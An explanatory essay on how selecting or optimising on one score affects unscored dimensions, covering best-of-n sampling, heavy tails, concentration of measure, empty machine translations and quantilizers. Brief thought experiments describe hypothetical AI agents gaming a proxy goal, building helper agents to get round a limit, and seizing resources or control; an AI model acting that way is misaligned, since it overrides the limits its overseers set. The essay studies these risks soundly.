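# Selection in high-dimensional option spaces and extremity on unscored dimensions

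## The claim that optimisers push ignored variables to extremes

Many procedures choose one option from a large number by ranking them on a single measure. An employer ranks applicants by test score, a breeder ranks cows by milk yield, and a company ranks a language model's draft answers by a score that a second model computes. Every option also has features that the measure leaves out. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, have long argued that these features tend to take extreme values when there are many options and the ranking is strict. The argument matters to them because nobody can write down everything that people care about, so any goal that people give a machine will omit something.

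The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k < n of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie and of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

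Russell made the remark in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had argued in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), on the website Edge.org, that talk of machines taking over resembled religion more than engineering. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the surrounding passage. Just before the remark, Russell said that any sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire physical and computational resources, because they help with whatever task it has. With more resources, a system can push a neglected variable further than it could if it were confined to a small task.

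Russell offered no proof and no conditions, only the word "often".

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, calls the same tendency edge instantiation. The entry *Edge instantiation* in Arbital, an online reference work he helped to build, defines it as the hypothesis that, for most goals people might formalise or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of solutions. To a human, that outcome would look like a weird extreme of what was meant, or like something else altogether.

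The standard example is a thought experiment about smiles. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. He meant this to produce happiness, but Yudkowsky replied that the maximum of such a goal would be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. If the system has a mass M of material and each face uses a mass m, it can make M/m faces. That number is largest when each face is as small as it can be while still passing as a smile, so maximising the goal pushes size to the bottom of its range even though size is not part of the goal.

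Arbital attributes the failure in the story to maximisation, not to the vagueness of "smile". If the instruction were merely vague, the system might pick any of the many objects that "smile" covers, and its pick could well be an ordinary face. A maximiser picks the smallest faces every time. The difference matters for repairs, because a patch that removes one extreme can leave the new maximum at another. Suppose an artificial agent has orders to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop, because more water counts as more success. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to carry the water. The owner then awards full marks for any outcome with at least four buckets in the cauldron, and the agent keeps refilling it to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

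These cases are invented, and other writers on AI safety have asked how far they generalise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says that Russell's claim is not obviously true. In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by clever new ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10<sup>60</sup> by taking over the world. An AI that maximises output has a reason to take over the world. An AI that needs only 15 widgets can apparently run the factory efficiently, leaving everything else roughly unchanged. So Russell's claim seems likely to hold when the AI pushes the scored variables to unusual values, and much less likely to hold when their targets are ordinary.

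The post then describes a gap in its own exception. Suppose the AI receives a score of −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets and fluctuates by chance. The expected score is −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)². Once the average is 15, the AI can raise its expected score only by reducing the variance, so a modest output target still rewards more reliability than any normal factory achieves. Pursuing that reliability might mean adding spare capacity, controlling suppliers and removing anyone who could interrupt production. Whether a real system would try to eliminate the last bit of variance depends on how hard it searches.

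### One example and its terms

A duller case is easier to reason about. A firm needs a receptionist and decides to hire by a typing test alone.

The *option space* is the set of all candidates the firm could choose, here everyone who might take the job. Each person is described by a long list of numbers, such as typing speed, patience, punctuality, salary demands and distance from the office, and each number is one dimension of the space. The *score* is the number the firm uses to rank candidates, in this case typing speed. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for what the firm wants, a good receptionist. Patience is an *unscored dimension*, a feature that is not part of the score, though the firm may care about it a great deal, perhaps more than about typing.

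The firm can search in two ways. One is to test n random applicants and hire the fastest, which is called *best-of-n sampling*. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the same procedure for language models, in which n answers are drawn and the one ranked highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences, is kept. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) With this method, the firm gets whatever patience the fastest typist happens to have.

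The firm can instead take on a trainee, find out which exercise adds the most speed, assign an hour of it, and repeat. Those hours may replace practice at dealing with visitors, and after a year the firm could have a receptionist unlike any applicant it has seen. This is *directed search*, which uses the structure or slope of the score to build better candidates. Gradient ascent takes small repeated steps in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under fixed limits, exploits the shape of those limits. Yudkowsky's molecular faces are also an example of what directed search can produce, since nobody would come across one by sampling ordinary smiles.

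### The objection from bounded search

Claims about edges concern the highest-scoring option, but real searches examine only a tiny part of the option space. If 100 yes-or-no traits describe an applicant, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible kinds of applicant, and a firm that tested a million people would meet fewer than one kind in 10<sup>24</sup>. It is unclear why such a search would get anywhere near an edge. The same doubt applies to the formal results. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which limited resources drive every feature outside the proxy to its minimum, describes where optimisation ends up in the long run but not how fast it gets there.

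The objection is strong for best-of-n sampling. OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of ordinary answers, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. Keeping the best of n answers is roughly like drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution, so the divergence is close to log n; the exact value is log n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of 64 answers, a setting that OpenAI used with a web-browsing model, the divergence is about 3.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI's researchers could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach 10 nats and more than a billion to reach 20.

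The same figures show a weakness in the objection. Reinforcement learning is a directed search, so it covered the distance without drawing 60,000 answers to every question, much as a coach can train a very fast typist without testing a million trainees. The number of candidates a search has examined is therefore a poor guide to how far it has gone, unless the candidates are independent random draws.

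Another answer from Arbital is that a system with few options may find only ordinary solutions and seem to work well, then reach extreme ones once it can search more widely. This is a reasonable warning against trusting early tests, but we cannot use it to tell whether a given search has already reached an extreme.

### Light and heavy tails

The usual reply to the objection is that even a short search can find something extreme if extremes are common enough. Whether they are depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as that of human height or any other normal distribution (bell curve), they become rare at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, they become rare more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal condition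 for a heavy tail, which is that e<sup>tx</sup> · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. This means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential e<sup>−tx</sup>.

Searching more options raises the extreme much faster when a quantity is heavy-tailed than when it is normally distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical bound that the best of n normal draws is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. If a heavy-tailed quantity instead has a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, one draw in a thousand exceeds about 32 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. Making a thousand times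 as many draws therefore multiplies the extreme by about 32 in the heavy-tailed case, but raises the normal bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

In the AI safety literature the quantity with the tail is usually the error in the score. Write the score as true value plus error, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably very tall. If they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Likewise, when the error has heavy tails and the value does not, a very high score most likely reflects one gigantic error and an unremarkable value. When both have light tails, the winner tends to have some of each, and harder selection goes on improving the value. Kwa and colleagues proved versions of both results, and the reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. So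 the usual reply is weakest in just the cases where somebody has checked. (Later work complicates the picture: in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), heavy-tailed rewards are harmless as long as the correct answers have the dominant tail.)

But a receptionist's patience does not enter the typing test score at all, even as error, so a theorem about the tail of the error does not determine what happens to patience when we select on that score.

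### Does geometry do the work?

If neither the score nor its error has heavy tails, does the geometry of the option space alone make the selected option extreme on something the score omits?

Whether maximising a score pushes an unscored variable to an extreme depends on the shape of the option set, as examples with two variables show. Let x be the score and let y be unscored. If the options fill the triangle where x and y are at least zero and x + y is at most 1, the maximum of x lies at (1, 0), where y is at its lowest possible value. If they fill the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, the maximum is again at (1, 0), but y is now in the middle of its range. If they fill an axis-aligned square, the score leaves y undetermined, because x can reach its maximum at any value of y. Only the triangle behaves as Russell described, although the score is the same and the maximisation is perfect in all three cases.

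An argument that runs from selection to harm needs three premises, and they can fail separately.

1. *Selection moves unscored dimensions.* There has to be a *selection shift*, meaning that the selected candidate's distribution on the dimension differs from that of a randomly drawn candidate. If patience has nothing to do with typing speed, hiring the fastest of a thousand typists leaves expected patience where it was.

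2. *It moves them far.* A receptionist slightly less patient than average is no extreme. With hundreds of dimensions there is a further trap, because a person whom the firm picked out of a hat would also be unusual in some respect or other. The comparison has to be with that person, and not with an imaginary applicant who is average in everything.

3. *The result is bad.* An extreme value on a dimension that nobody cares about does no harm. Neth keeps this premise apart from the claims about movement and argues that it needs support of its own. A university department that maximises its number of publications may let the significance of each paper sink to the minimum. Whether that leaves the department worse off than before depends on how much significance matters and on how much of it there was to lose.

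## What counts as extreme when options have many dimensions

Russell wrote about extreme values, and Yudkowsky wrote about edges and weird outcomes. A candidate can have one of these properties without the others. Some of them are common among unselected candidates, so finding them in a selected candidate is not evidence that selection produced them.

### Four senses of "extreme"

A candidate is *far out* on a dimension when its value is many standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average. A receptionist whose patience is four standard deviations below average is far out, since only about one person in 30,000 has so little patience.

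A candidate is *at a limit* on a dimension when no feasible candidate has a higher value, or none has a lower one. Maximising x over the triangle in the previous section put y at a limit. Values at a limit can be common. A receptionist who works no overtime is at the lower limit of overtime, and perhaps half the other applicants are too. Height has no sharp upper limit, so a very tall applicant is far from the typical height without being at a limit. The later results about corners concern limits.

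A candidate is *jointly unusual* when its combination of values is rare although each value alone is common. Suppose height and arm length are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and a man is one standard deviation taller than average but has arms one standard deviation shorter than average. About one man in six is as tall as he is, and about one in six has arms as short, but hardly anyone has both. To measure this, statisticians rescale the data so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread. Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* gives the formula Z = Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>(X − μ), where X is the candidate's list of values, μ is the average and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. The length of Z is the candidate's distance from the average after rescaling. For the man with short arms it is √20, or about 4.5, and only about one man in 22,000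 is at least that far from the average. For a man one standard deviation above average on both measurements, the length is about 1, which is ordinary.

Finally, people can consider a candidate *strange or bad*. No measure of distance can determine this, since a receptionist who is only slightly less honest than average might steal from the till. Geometry alone can only show that a candidate is far out, at a limit or jointly unusual.

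### Unselected candidates are extreme too

Suppose each candidate has 1,000 independent, normally distributed dimensions. The chance of lying within three standard deviations of the average is 99.73% on any one dimension and 0.9973<sup>1000</sup>, or about 7%, on all of them. So about 93% of randomly drawn candidates are more than three standard deviations from the average on at least one dimension, and candidates have 2.7 such dimensions on average. The share with at least one such dimension is 24% when there are 100 dimensions and under 3% when there are ten.

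Real features are correlated, which makes candidates less varied than this, but people who are average in every respect are still very hard to find. Gilbert Daniels (1952) looked for one among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel in *The "Average Man"?*, written to warn engineers against designing equipment for an average body. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on one of them if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most measurements, that range included a quarter to a third of the men. He then applied the ten tests in turn, discarding everyone who failed.

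| Measurement | Men left | Men left if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

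The right-hand column is calculated from Daniels's counts of how many men were average on each measurement alone. Because the measurements were correlated, twelve men remained after six tests, when independence would have left one or two. Even so, no one passed all ten. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the last two men. Only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below the 30th percentile and 9 above the 70th.

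In *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (2022), Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel (about one in 2,000) passed all ten tests, so the all-round average person does exist. None of the 2,391 civilians passed all ten.

Daniels's men were not extreme in any of the four senses. A man failed to count as average if he was even slightly outside the middle band on one measurement. The study undermines the use of an all-round average person as the standard of comparison.

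Suppose the firm hires the fastest of a thousand typists, measures 1,000 other traits, and finds that the new receptionist is far out on three of them. A person chosen at random would be far out on 2.7 traits on average, so this result is no reason to blame the typing test. Only a selection shift is evidence that selection produces extremes. To detect one, the firm would have to name the trait before looking at the data, hire many people by the test, and compare them with people hired at random.

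A real shift can also be easy to miss. If selecting receptionists by typing test lowered their average patience by half a standard deviation, no single hire would look remarkable. But receptionists with patience three standard deviations below the old average would become nearly five times as common.

### The thin shell

When there are many independent dimensions, random candidates nearly all lie at about the same distance from the average candidate. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent normal dimensions, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the squared distance is the sum of 1,000 squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2000, or about 45. Taking the square root gives a distance of about 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost every candidate therefore lies in a thin shell between 29.5 and 33.7 from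 the average.

Options cluster near the shell, even though the bell curve's density is highest at the centre, because there is almost no volume near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is e<sup>500</sup>, or about 10<sup>217</sup>, times the density on the shell. But a ball with half the shell's radius has only 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, of the volume of a ball with the shell's full radius, which more than offsets the higher density.

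Vershynin proves a general version for n independent dimensions with mean 0, variance 1 and tails about as light as a normal distribution's. The chance that a point's distance from the mean differs from √n by t or more is at most 2exp(−ct²/K⁴), where c is a constant and K is larger when the tails are heavier. This bound doesn't depend on n, so the shell's thickness stays the same as its radius grows with √n.

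The dimensions don't have to be independent. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that the shell has bounded thickness for every log-concave distribution, after rescaling to make the dimensions uncorrelated and equally spread. Log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms, are light-tailed and include the uniform distribution over any convex region, such as a triangle, a disc or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Without this rescaling, the shell can be much thicker. If one hidden factor fixed all 1,000 traits at once, the distance would be 31.6 times the size of a single normal variable, and it could easily be anywhere from 0 to 95.

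Distance from the centre is one example of a smooth function. More precisely, a function f is Lipschitz with constant L if moving a candidate by a distance d changes f by at most Ld. For independent standard normal dimensions, every such function satisfies

P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²/L²),

where E f(X) is its average and c is again a constant (1/2 will do). This is concentration of measure. The usual proof starts from a result on how quickly a region's probability grows as the region expands, which also bears on how near a small region lies to most candidates, a matter for the later comparison of search methods.

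Under this bound, a typical candidate can still be far from average on some dimensions. A single dimension is a Lipschitz function with L = 1, so the bound allows it the full spread of a normal variable. The average of all 1,000 dimensions has L = 1/√1000, about 0.03, so it barely varies from one candidate to the next. The largest deviation on any dimension also has L = 1, and in about 87% of draws it lies between three and four standard deviations. A candidate with no large deviation on any dimension would therefore be unusual.

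Distance from the centre is also a poor way to detect selection. If selection raised each of the 1,000 dimensions by 0.1 standard deviations, the typical distance would rise from 31.6 to about 31.8, which is well within the normal variation. The sum of the dimensions, however, would rise by more than three of its own standard deviations.

### The most probable candidate

When the options are sequences of symbols rather than points in space, the counterpart of the shell is the typical set. *The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003), a textbook chapter on information theory, explains the typical set with strings of 100 binary digits, which we can treat as 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

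If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Its probability is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, times less probable, but there are 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> such sequences and only one with no tails. The number of tails is therefore usually 10, give or take 3, and 97% of the time it is between 4 and 16.

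The entropy H is the average of −log₂ P(x) per flip, where P(x) is the probability of the sequence x. For this coin, H is 0.469 bits per flip, or 46.9 bits for all 100 flips. The typical set contains every sequence whose own value of −log₂ P(x) per flip is within some tolerance of H. With a tolerance of 0.29 bits, which MacKay uses for 100 flips, the set contains the sequences with between 1 and 19 tails, which together hold 99.8% of the probability. The most probable sequence, all heads, is outside the set because it has only 15.2 bits in total, or 0.152 per flip, which is more than 0.29 below H.

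Excluding the all-heads sequence from the typical set is partly a convention. The smallest set that holds 99.8% of the probability would include it, but leaving it out loses almost no probability because it is only one sequence. MacKay also warns that the members of the typical set are not equally probable. With this tolerance, the most likely member is about 2<sup>57</sup> times as probable as the least likely.

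Still, the all-heads sequence is a good example of a jointly unusual candidate. Each flip lands on its more likely side, and only the total number of tails is unusual, at 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. A perfect maximiser that scores sequences by their probability would return this sequence, whereas the best of 1,000 random draws would usually have one or two tails. With 1,000 flips, the chance of drawing all heads falls to about 2 × 10<sup>−46</sup>, so random sampling would almost certainly never find the sequence, but a directed search could construct it immediately.

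None of this requires a heavy-tailed distribution. But the score here is just the number of heads, so the extreme is on a dimension that the score measures. In one case from machine translation, the extreme appeared on a dimension that nobody had meant to score.

### When the best translation was no translation

The neural translation systems of the late 2010s assigned a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the words written so far. The probability of a whole translation was the product of its words' probabilities. There were far too many possible translations to check them all, so programs used beam search, which extends a small number of partial translations, often ten, and keeps only the most probable at each step.

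Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute a model's most probable translation. Adding a word to a translation always lowers its probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran the program on 2,169 English sentences, using a standard English-to-German model.

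The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those misses made its translations usable. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most probable translation was almost always empty. A stronger model also gave an empty translation the highest probability in 25.8% of cases.

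Part of the explanation is the same arithmetic as in the coin example. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, which share the probability. If the best choice for each of 20 words has a probability of 0.5, the best full translation has a probability of about one in a million. An empty translation with a probability of one in 100,000 is then more probable, even if that figure accurately reflects how rarely translators leave a sentence out. Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the problem to the model, which they found has a built-in bias towards short outputs. Both explanations can be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

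In the experiments, perfect maximisation did great harm through length and apparently very little through anything else. When the researchers required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, the results clustered not far above the new minimum, much as Arbital's patches moved the extreme somewhere else. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search, although exact search had the advantage of knowing the right length.

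Selection shifted an unscored dimension, translation length, to its lower limit, where the translation is empty. The score had no separate term for length, but every extra word lowered the score.

### Likelihood and sameness in current language models

Chat systems now mostly avoid this problem by not maximising. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), they no longer use beam search and instead draw each word at random from an adjusted distribution. Without the adjustment, they would have the same problem as choosing receptionists at random. If implausible words make up 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-word passage will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Systems therefore usually draw only from the smallest set of words that holds 90% to 95% of the probability.

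Recent comparisons support the move away from maximising probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), people rated text on a five-point scale. Text from beam search averaged 2.00, the lowest of the methods, and human text averaged 3.26. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used a probability cut-off to judge whether answers to mathematical and common-sense questions were correct. Raising the cut-off helped at first, because very improbable answers were usually wrong, but beyond a certain point it made the judgements worse. The paper concludes that probability works better as a minimum requirement than as a target. For fiction, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) similarly found that quality often peaked at a middling level of uncertainty, and that models write more predictably than professionals.

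Moving part of the way towards the most probable output can still be useful. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) cites growing evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning largely by concentrating a model's output on lines of reasoning that were already likely under the model. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), gets a similar effect without training by sampling whole sequences in proportion to their probability raised to a power α greater than 1. For the biased coin, α = 2 cuts the expected number of tails from 10 to 1.2, so even mild sharpening moves samples well away from typical sequences.

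Sharpening whole sequences also differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each word separately. Suppose a text starts with word A 40% of the time and word B 60% of the time. A has only one continuation, while B has three equally likely ones. Squaring the word probabilities gives A a 31% chance, but squaring the sequence probabilities gives it 57%, because B's share is split three ways. In much the same way, the empty translation beat the full ones because their probability was split among many wordings.

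Loss of variety is a separate problem that random sampling hasn't solved. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models give repetitive answers to open-ended questions, and that different models give similar answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on listing words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families.

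Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether training that rewards high scores makes a model's answers similar. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at successive stages of training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions and involves no reward, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. With suitable prompts, models that had not been through even the first stage also favoured certain answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on an example that compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers, and they had to repeat the example five to seven times before the model adopted the comparison.

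These answers were all random draws, so a search for the most probable output cannot explain why they are alike. The model's distribution is narrow, so its answers are similar even without selection. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that selection pushes ignored features to extremes, although the small increase in the later stages may be a selection effect. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that the models can write novel poems but seldom do. For unusual prompts, their poems were nearly as varied as those of human poets.

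## What picking the best of many random candidates does to the other dimensions

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest search to analyse, because the n candidates are independent and the choice depends only on the score. Suppose the firm tests a million applicants and hires the fastest typist. The new receptionist's speed will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. How patient the receptionist is likely to be depends on how patience is related to speed, and if the two are jointly normal, their correlation fully describes that relation.

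### The normal case

Measure speed S and patience Y in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be their correlation. If the two are jointly normal, patience splits into two parts:

Y = rS + √(1 − r²) · ε,

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of S. The term rS is what speed predicts about patience, and ε stands for everything else. The firm looks only at S, so the winner's ε is an ordinary random draw, just as it would be if the firm had picked a name out of a hat. The winner's expected patience is therefore r times the winner's expected score. Among winners with the same score, patience has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) instead of 1.

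| Correlation with the score | Shift, best of 1,000 | Shift, best of a million | Spread at a given score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 3.89 | 0.60 |

If the correlation r between test score and patience is 0, selection has no effect on patience, however many people the firm tests. If r is 0.8, the best of a million applicants is 3.9 standard deviations more patient than average. A negative correlation of the same size lowers patience by the same amount. If r is −0.3, the best of a million has about a 5% chance of being more than three standard deviations less patient than average, which is 40 times the chance for a random applicant.

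Statisticians call the winner's patience a concomitant of an order statistic. The order statistics are the scores sorted from lowest to highest, and the concomitant of each is the same candidate's value on the other variable. *The Borel-Cantelli Lemma for Markov Sequences of Events* (2013) traces the concept to papers by David (1973) and Bhattacharya (1974). David and Galambos worked out the concomitant's exact variance, which is 1 − r² plus r² times the variance of the winning score. For a million draws, the winning score varies by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so at r = 0.8 the second term raises the standard deviation of the winner's patience from 0.60 to 0.63.

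The formula is reliable enough to use in reverse. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses it this way in a search method for recommender systems, which looks for the items whose lists of numbers best match a user's list. The method draws many random directions, picks the one closest to the user's list, and ranks the items by their values in that direction. Each value is a concomitant, and dividing it by √(2 log D), where D is the number of directions, estimates how well the item matches the user. Practical versions found the top ten items at least 100 times faster than checking every item, with at least 90% accuracy on many large data sets.

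### A limited total

A score cannot be strongly correlated with many independent dimensions at once, so a candidate with 1,000 dimensions does not offer 1,000 chances for something to go wrong.

Suppose the score and the dimensions X₁, X₂, … each have variance 1, the dimensions are independent, and the score has correlation rᵢ with Xᵢ. The best linear prediction of the score from the dimensions is r₁X₁ + r₂X₂ + …. Because the dimensions are independent, this prediction has variance r₁² + r₂² + …. That variance cannot exceed the variance of the score, so the squared correlations add up to at most 1.

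Each dimension's shift is its correlation times the winning score, so the squared shifts add up to at most the square of the winning score, or about 23.7 for the best of a million. The shift can be entirely in one dimension, moving it by 4.9 standard deviations, or spread across several. At most 23 dimensions can shift by one standard deviation or more, at most five by two or more, and at most two by three or more. These limits are the same whether the candidates have 50 dimensions or 50,000.

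Suppose typing speed is the sum of equal contributions from 1,000 independent traits, such as finger length, eyesight and hours of sleep, none of which the firm records. Each trait has a correlation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, with speed. The fastest of a million typists is 4.9 standard deviations above average in speed, but only about 0.15 above average in each trait.

High dimension also makes accidental correlations small. If a feature is a weighted sum of the 1,000 traits, with weights unrelated to typing, its correlation with speed will typically be about 0.03, positive or negative. The chance that the correlation exceeds 0.1 in either direction is about one in 600. With only ten traits, the typical correlation would be about 0.3, and picking the fastest of a million draws would typically shift the feature by about 1.5 standard deviations.

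The total applies to independent dimensions, but the features people name may not be independent. If restlessness, impatience, irritability and 50 similar traits are all close to copies of one temperament, and this temperament has a correlation of 0.8 with speed, then all of them will shift by nearly 3.9 standard deviations. To apply the limit, we first have to rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread, as in the calculation for the man with short arms. The rescaled shift is at most 4.9, even though more than 50 of the original features would look extreme.

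Small shifts in individual traits can add up to a large shift in their total. If the firm cares about the total of the 1,000 traits and not about any one of them, the total moves the full 4.9 because it has a correlation of 1 with speed.

### Relations that correlation misses

When the distribution is not jointly normal, an unscored feature can have zero correlation with the score and still shift a long way.

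Suppose 10% of applicants have crammed for the typing test. Cramming helps some and tires others, so their average speed is the same as everyone else's, but their speeds are 1.5 times as spread out. Cramming is therefore uncorrelated with speed. Yet the fastest of 1,000 applicants is a crammer about three times in four, and the fastest of a million almost always is, because very high speeds are much more common in the group with the wider spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyses a similar competition between correct and incorrect answers from a language model. In its example with normally distributed rewards, the result depends partly on the ratio of the two groups' spreads.

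A feature can also depend on the score nonlinearly. Suppose wrist strain is the square of standardized typing speed S, so that unusually slow and unusually fast typists both have high strain. Strain is then uncorrelated with speed, but the fastest of a million typists has strain about 16 standard deviations above average. This happens even though strain has a light-tailed distribution, in which the probability of large values falls exponentially.

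In both examples, the winner is unusual because of how the feature behaves among high scorers, and the correlation over all applicants does not describe that behavior. Best-of-n changes the distribution of the score but leaves the distribution of everything else unchanged among candidates with a given score. So to predict the shift in general, we need to know what candidates with very high scores are like. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) uses concomitants to study the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together.

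*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) drew 5,000 continuations from each of two partial answers to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and scored them with a reward model. The distributions were often lopsided in the middle, but their upper tails were close to those of a normal distribution cut off at a limit. This supports using normal formulas for the winning score, but it doesn't show that other features of the answers are jointly normal with the score.

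### No outcome becomes more than n times as likely

If a fraction p of ordinary candidates has some property, the winner of n draws has it with probability at most np, whatever the distribution or score. The winner can have the property only if at least one of the n candidates does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the candidates' individual probabilities, which is np.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same limit in more detail. Each candidate has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the population that scores lower. The winner's rank is below u only if all n ranks are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random candidate. This density never exceeds n and is close to n near the top. It is almost zero in the middle, so best-of-n nearly eliminates average scorers.

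About one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations less patient than average. If the firm tests 100 applicants, its chance of hiring such a person is at most one in 300, even if the typing test perfectly measures impatience. If it tests a thousand, the limit is about one in 30. If it tests a million, the limit, np, is greater than 1 and no longer constrains the chance.

The limit is much stronger for combinations of independent extremes, because these are so rare. With 1,000 independent normal dimensions, fewer than one random candidate in 100 million is more than four standard deviations from the average on five or more of them. The best of a million therefore has less than a 1% chance of being that extreme, even if an enemy of the firm designed the score to pick such candidates. If only four extreme dimensions were required, the enemy would succeed about half the time.

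### Quantilizers

A proposal for making AI systems safer relies on the same limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested replacing a maximiser with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of actions. As summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designer first chooses a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The system then ranks the actions by its utility function and draws one from, for example, the top 10% or 1%.

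A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as an agent that samples at random from the base distribution. If actions cause some harm that the utility function omits, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times as large as from random sampling, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as large. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

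Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, since it makes no outcome more than n times as likely, but its average score is slightly lower. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the best of a million draws averages 4.86, compared with 4.95 for a random pick from the top millionth.

This kind of guarantee is very useful when n is ten but barely useful when n is a million. If an ordinary action has an expected hidden cost of one dollar, the upper bound on the expected hidden cost is ten dollars for the best of ten actions and a million dollars for the best of a million.

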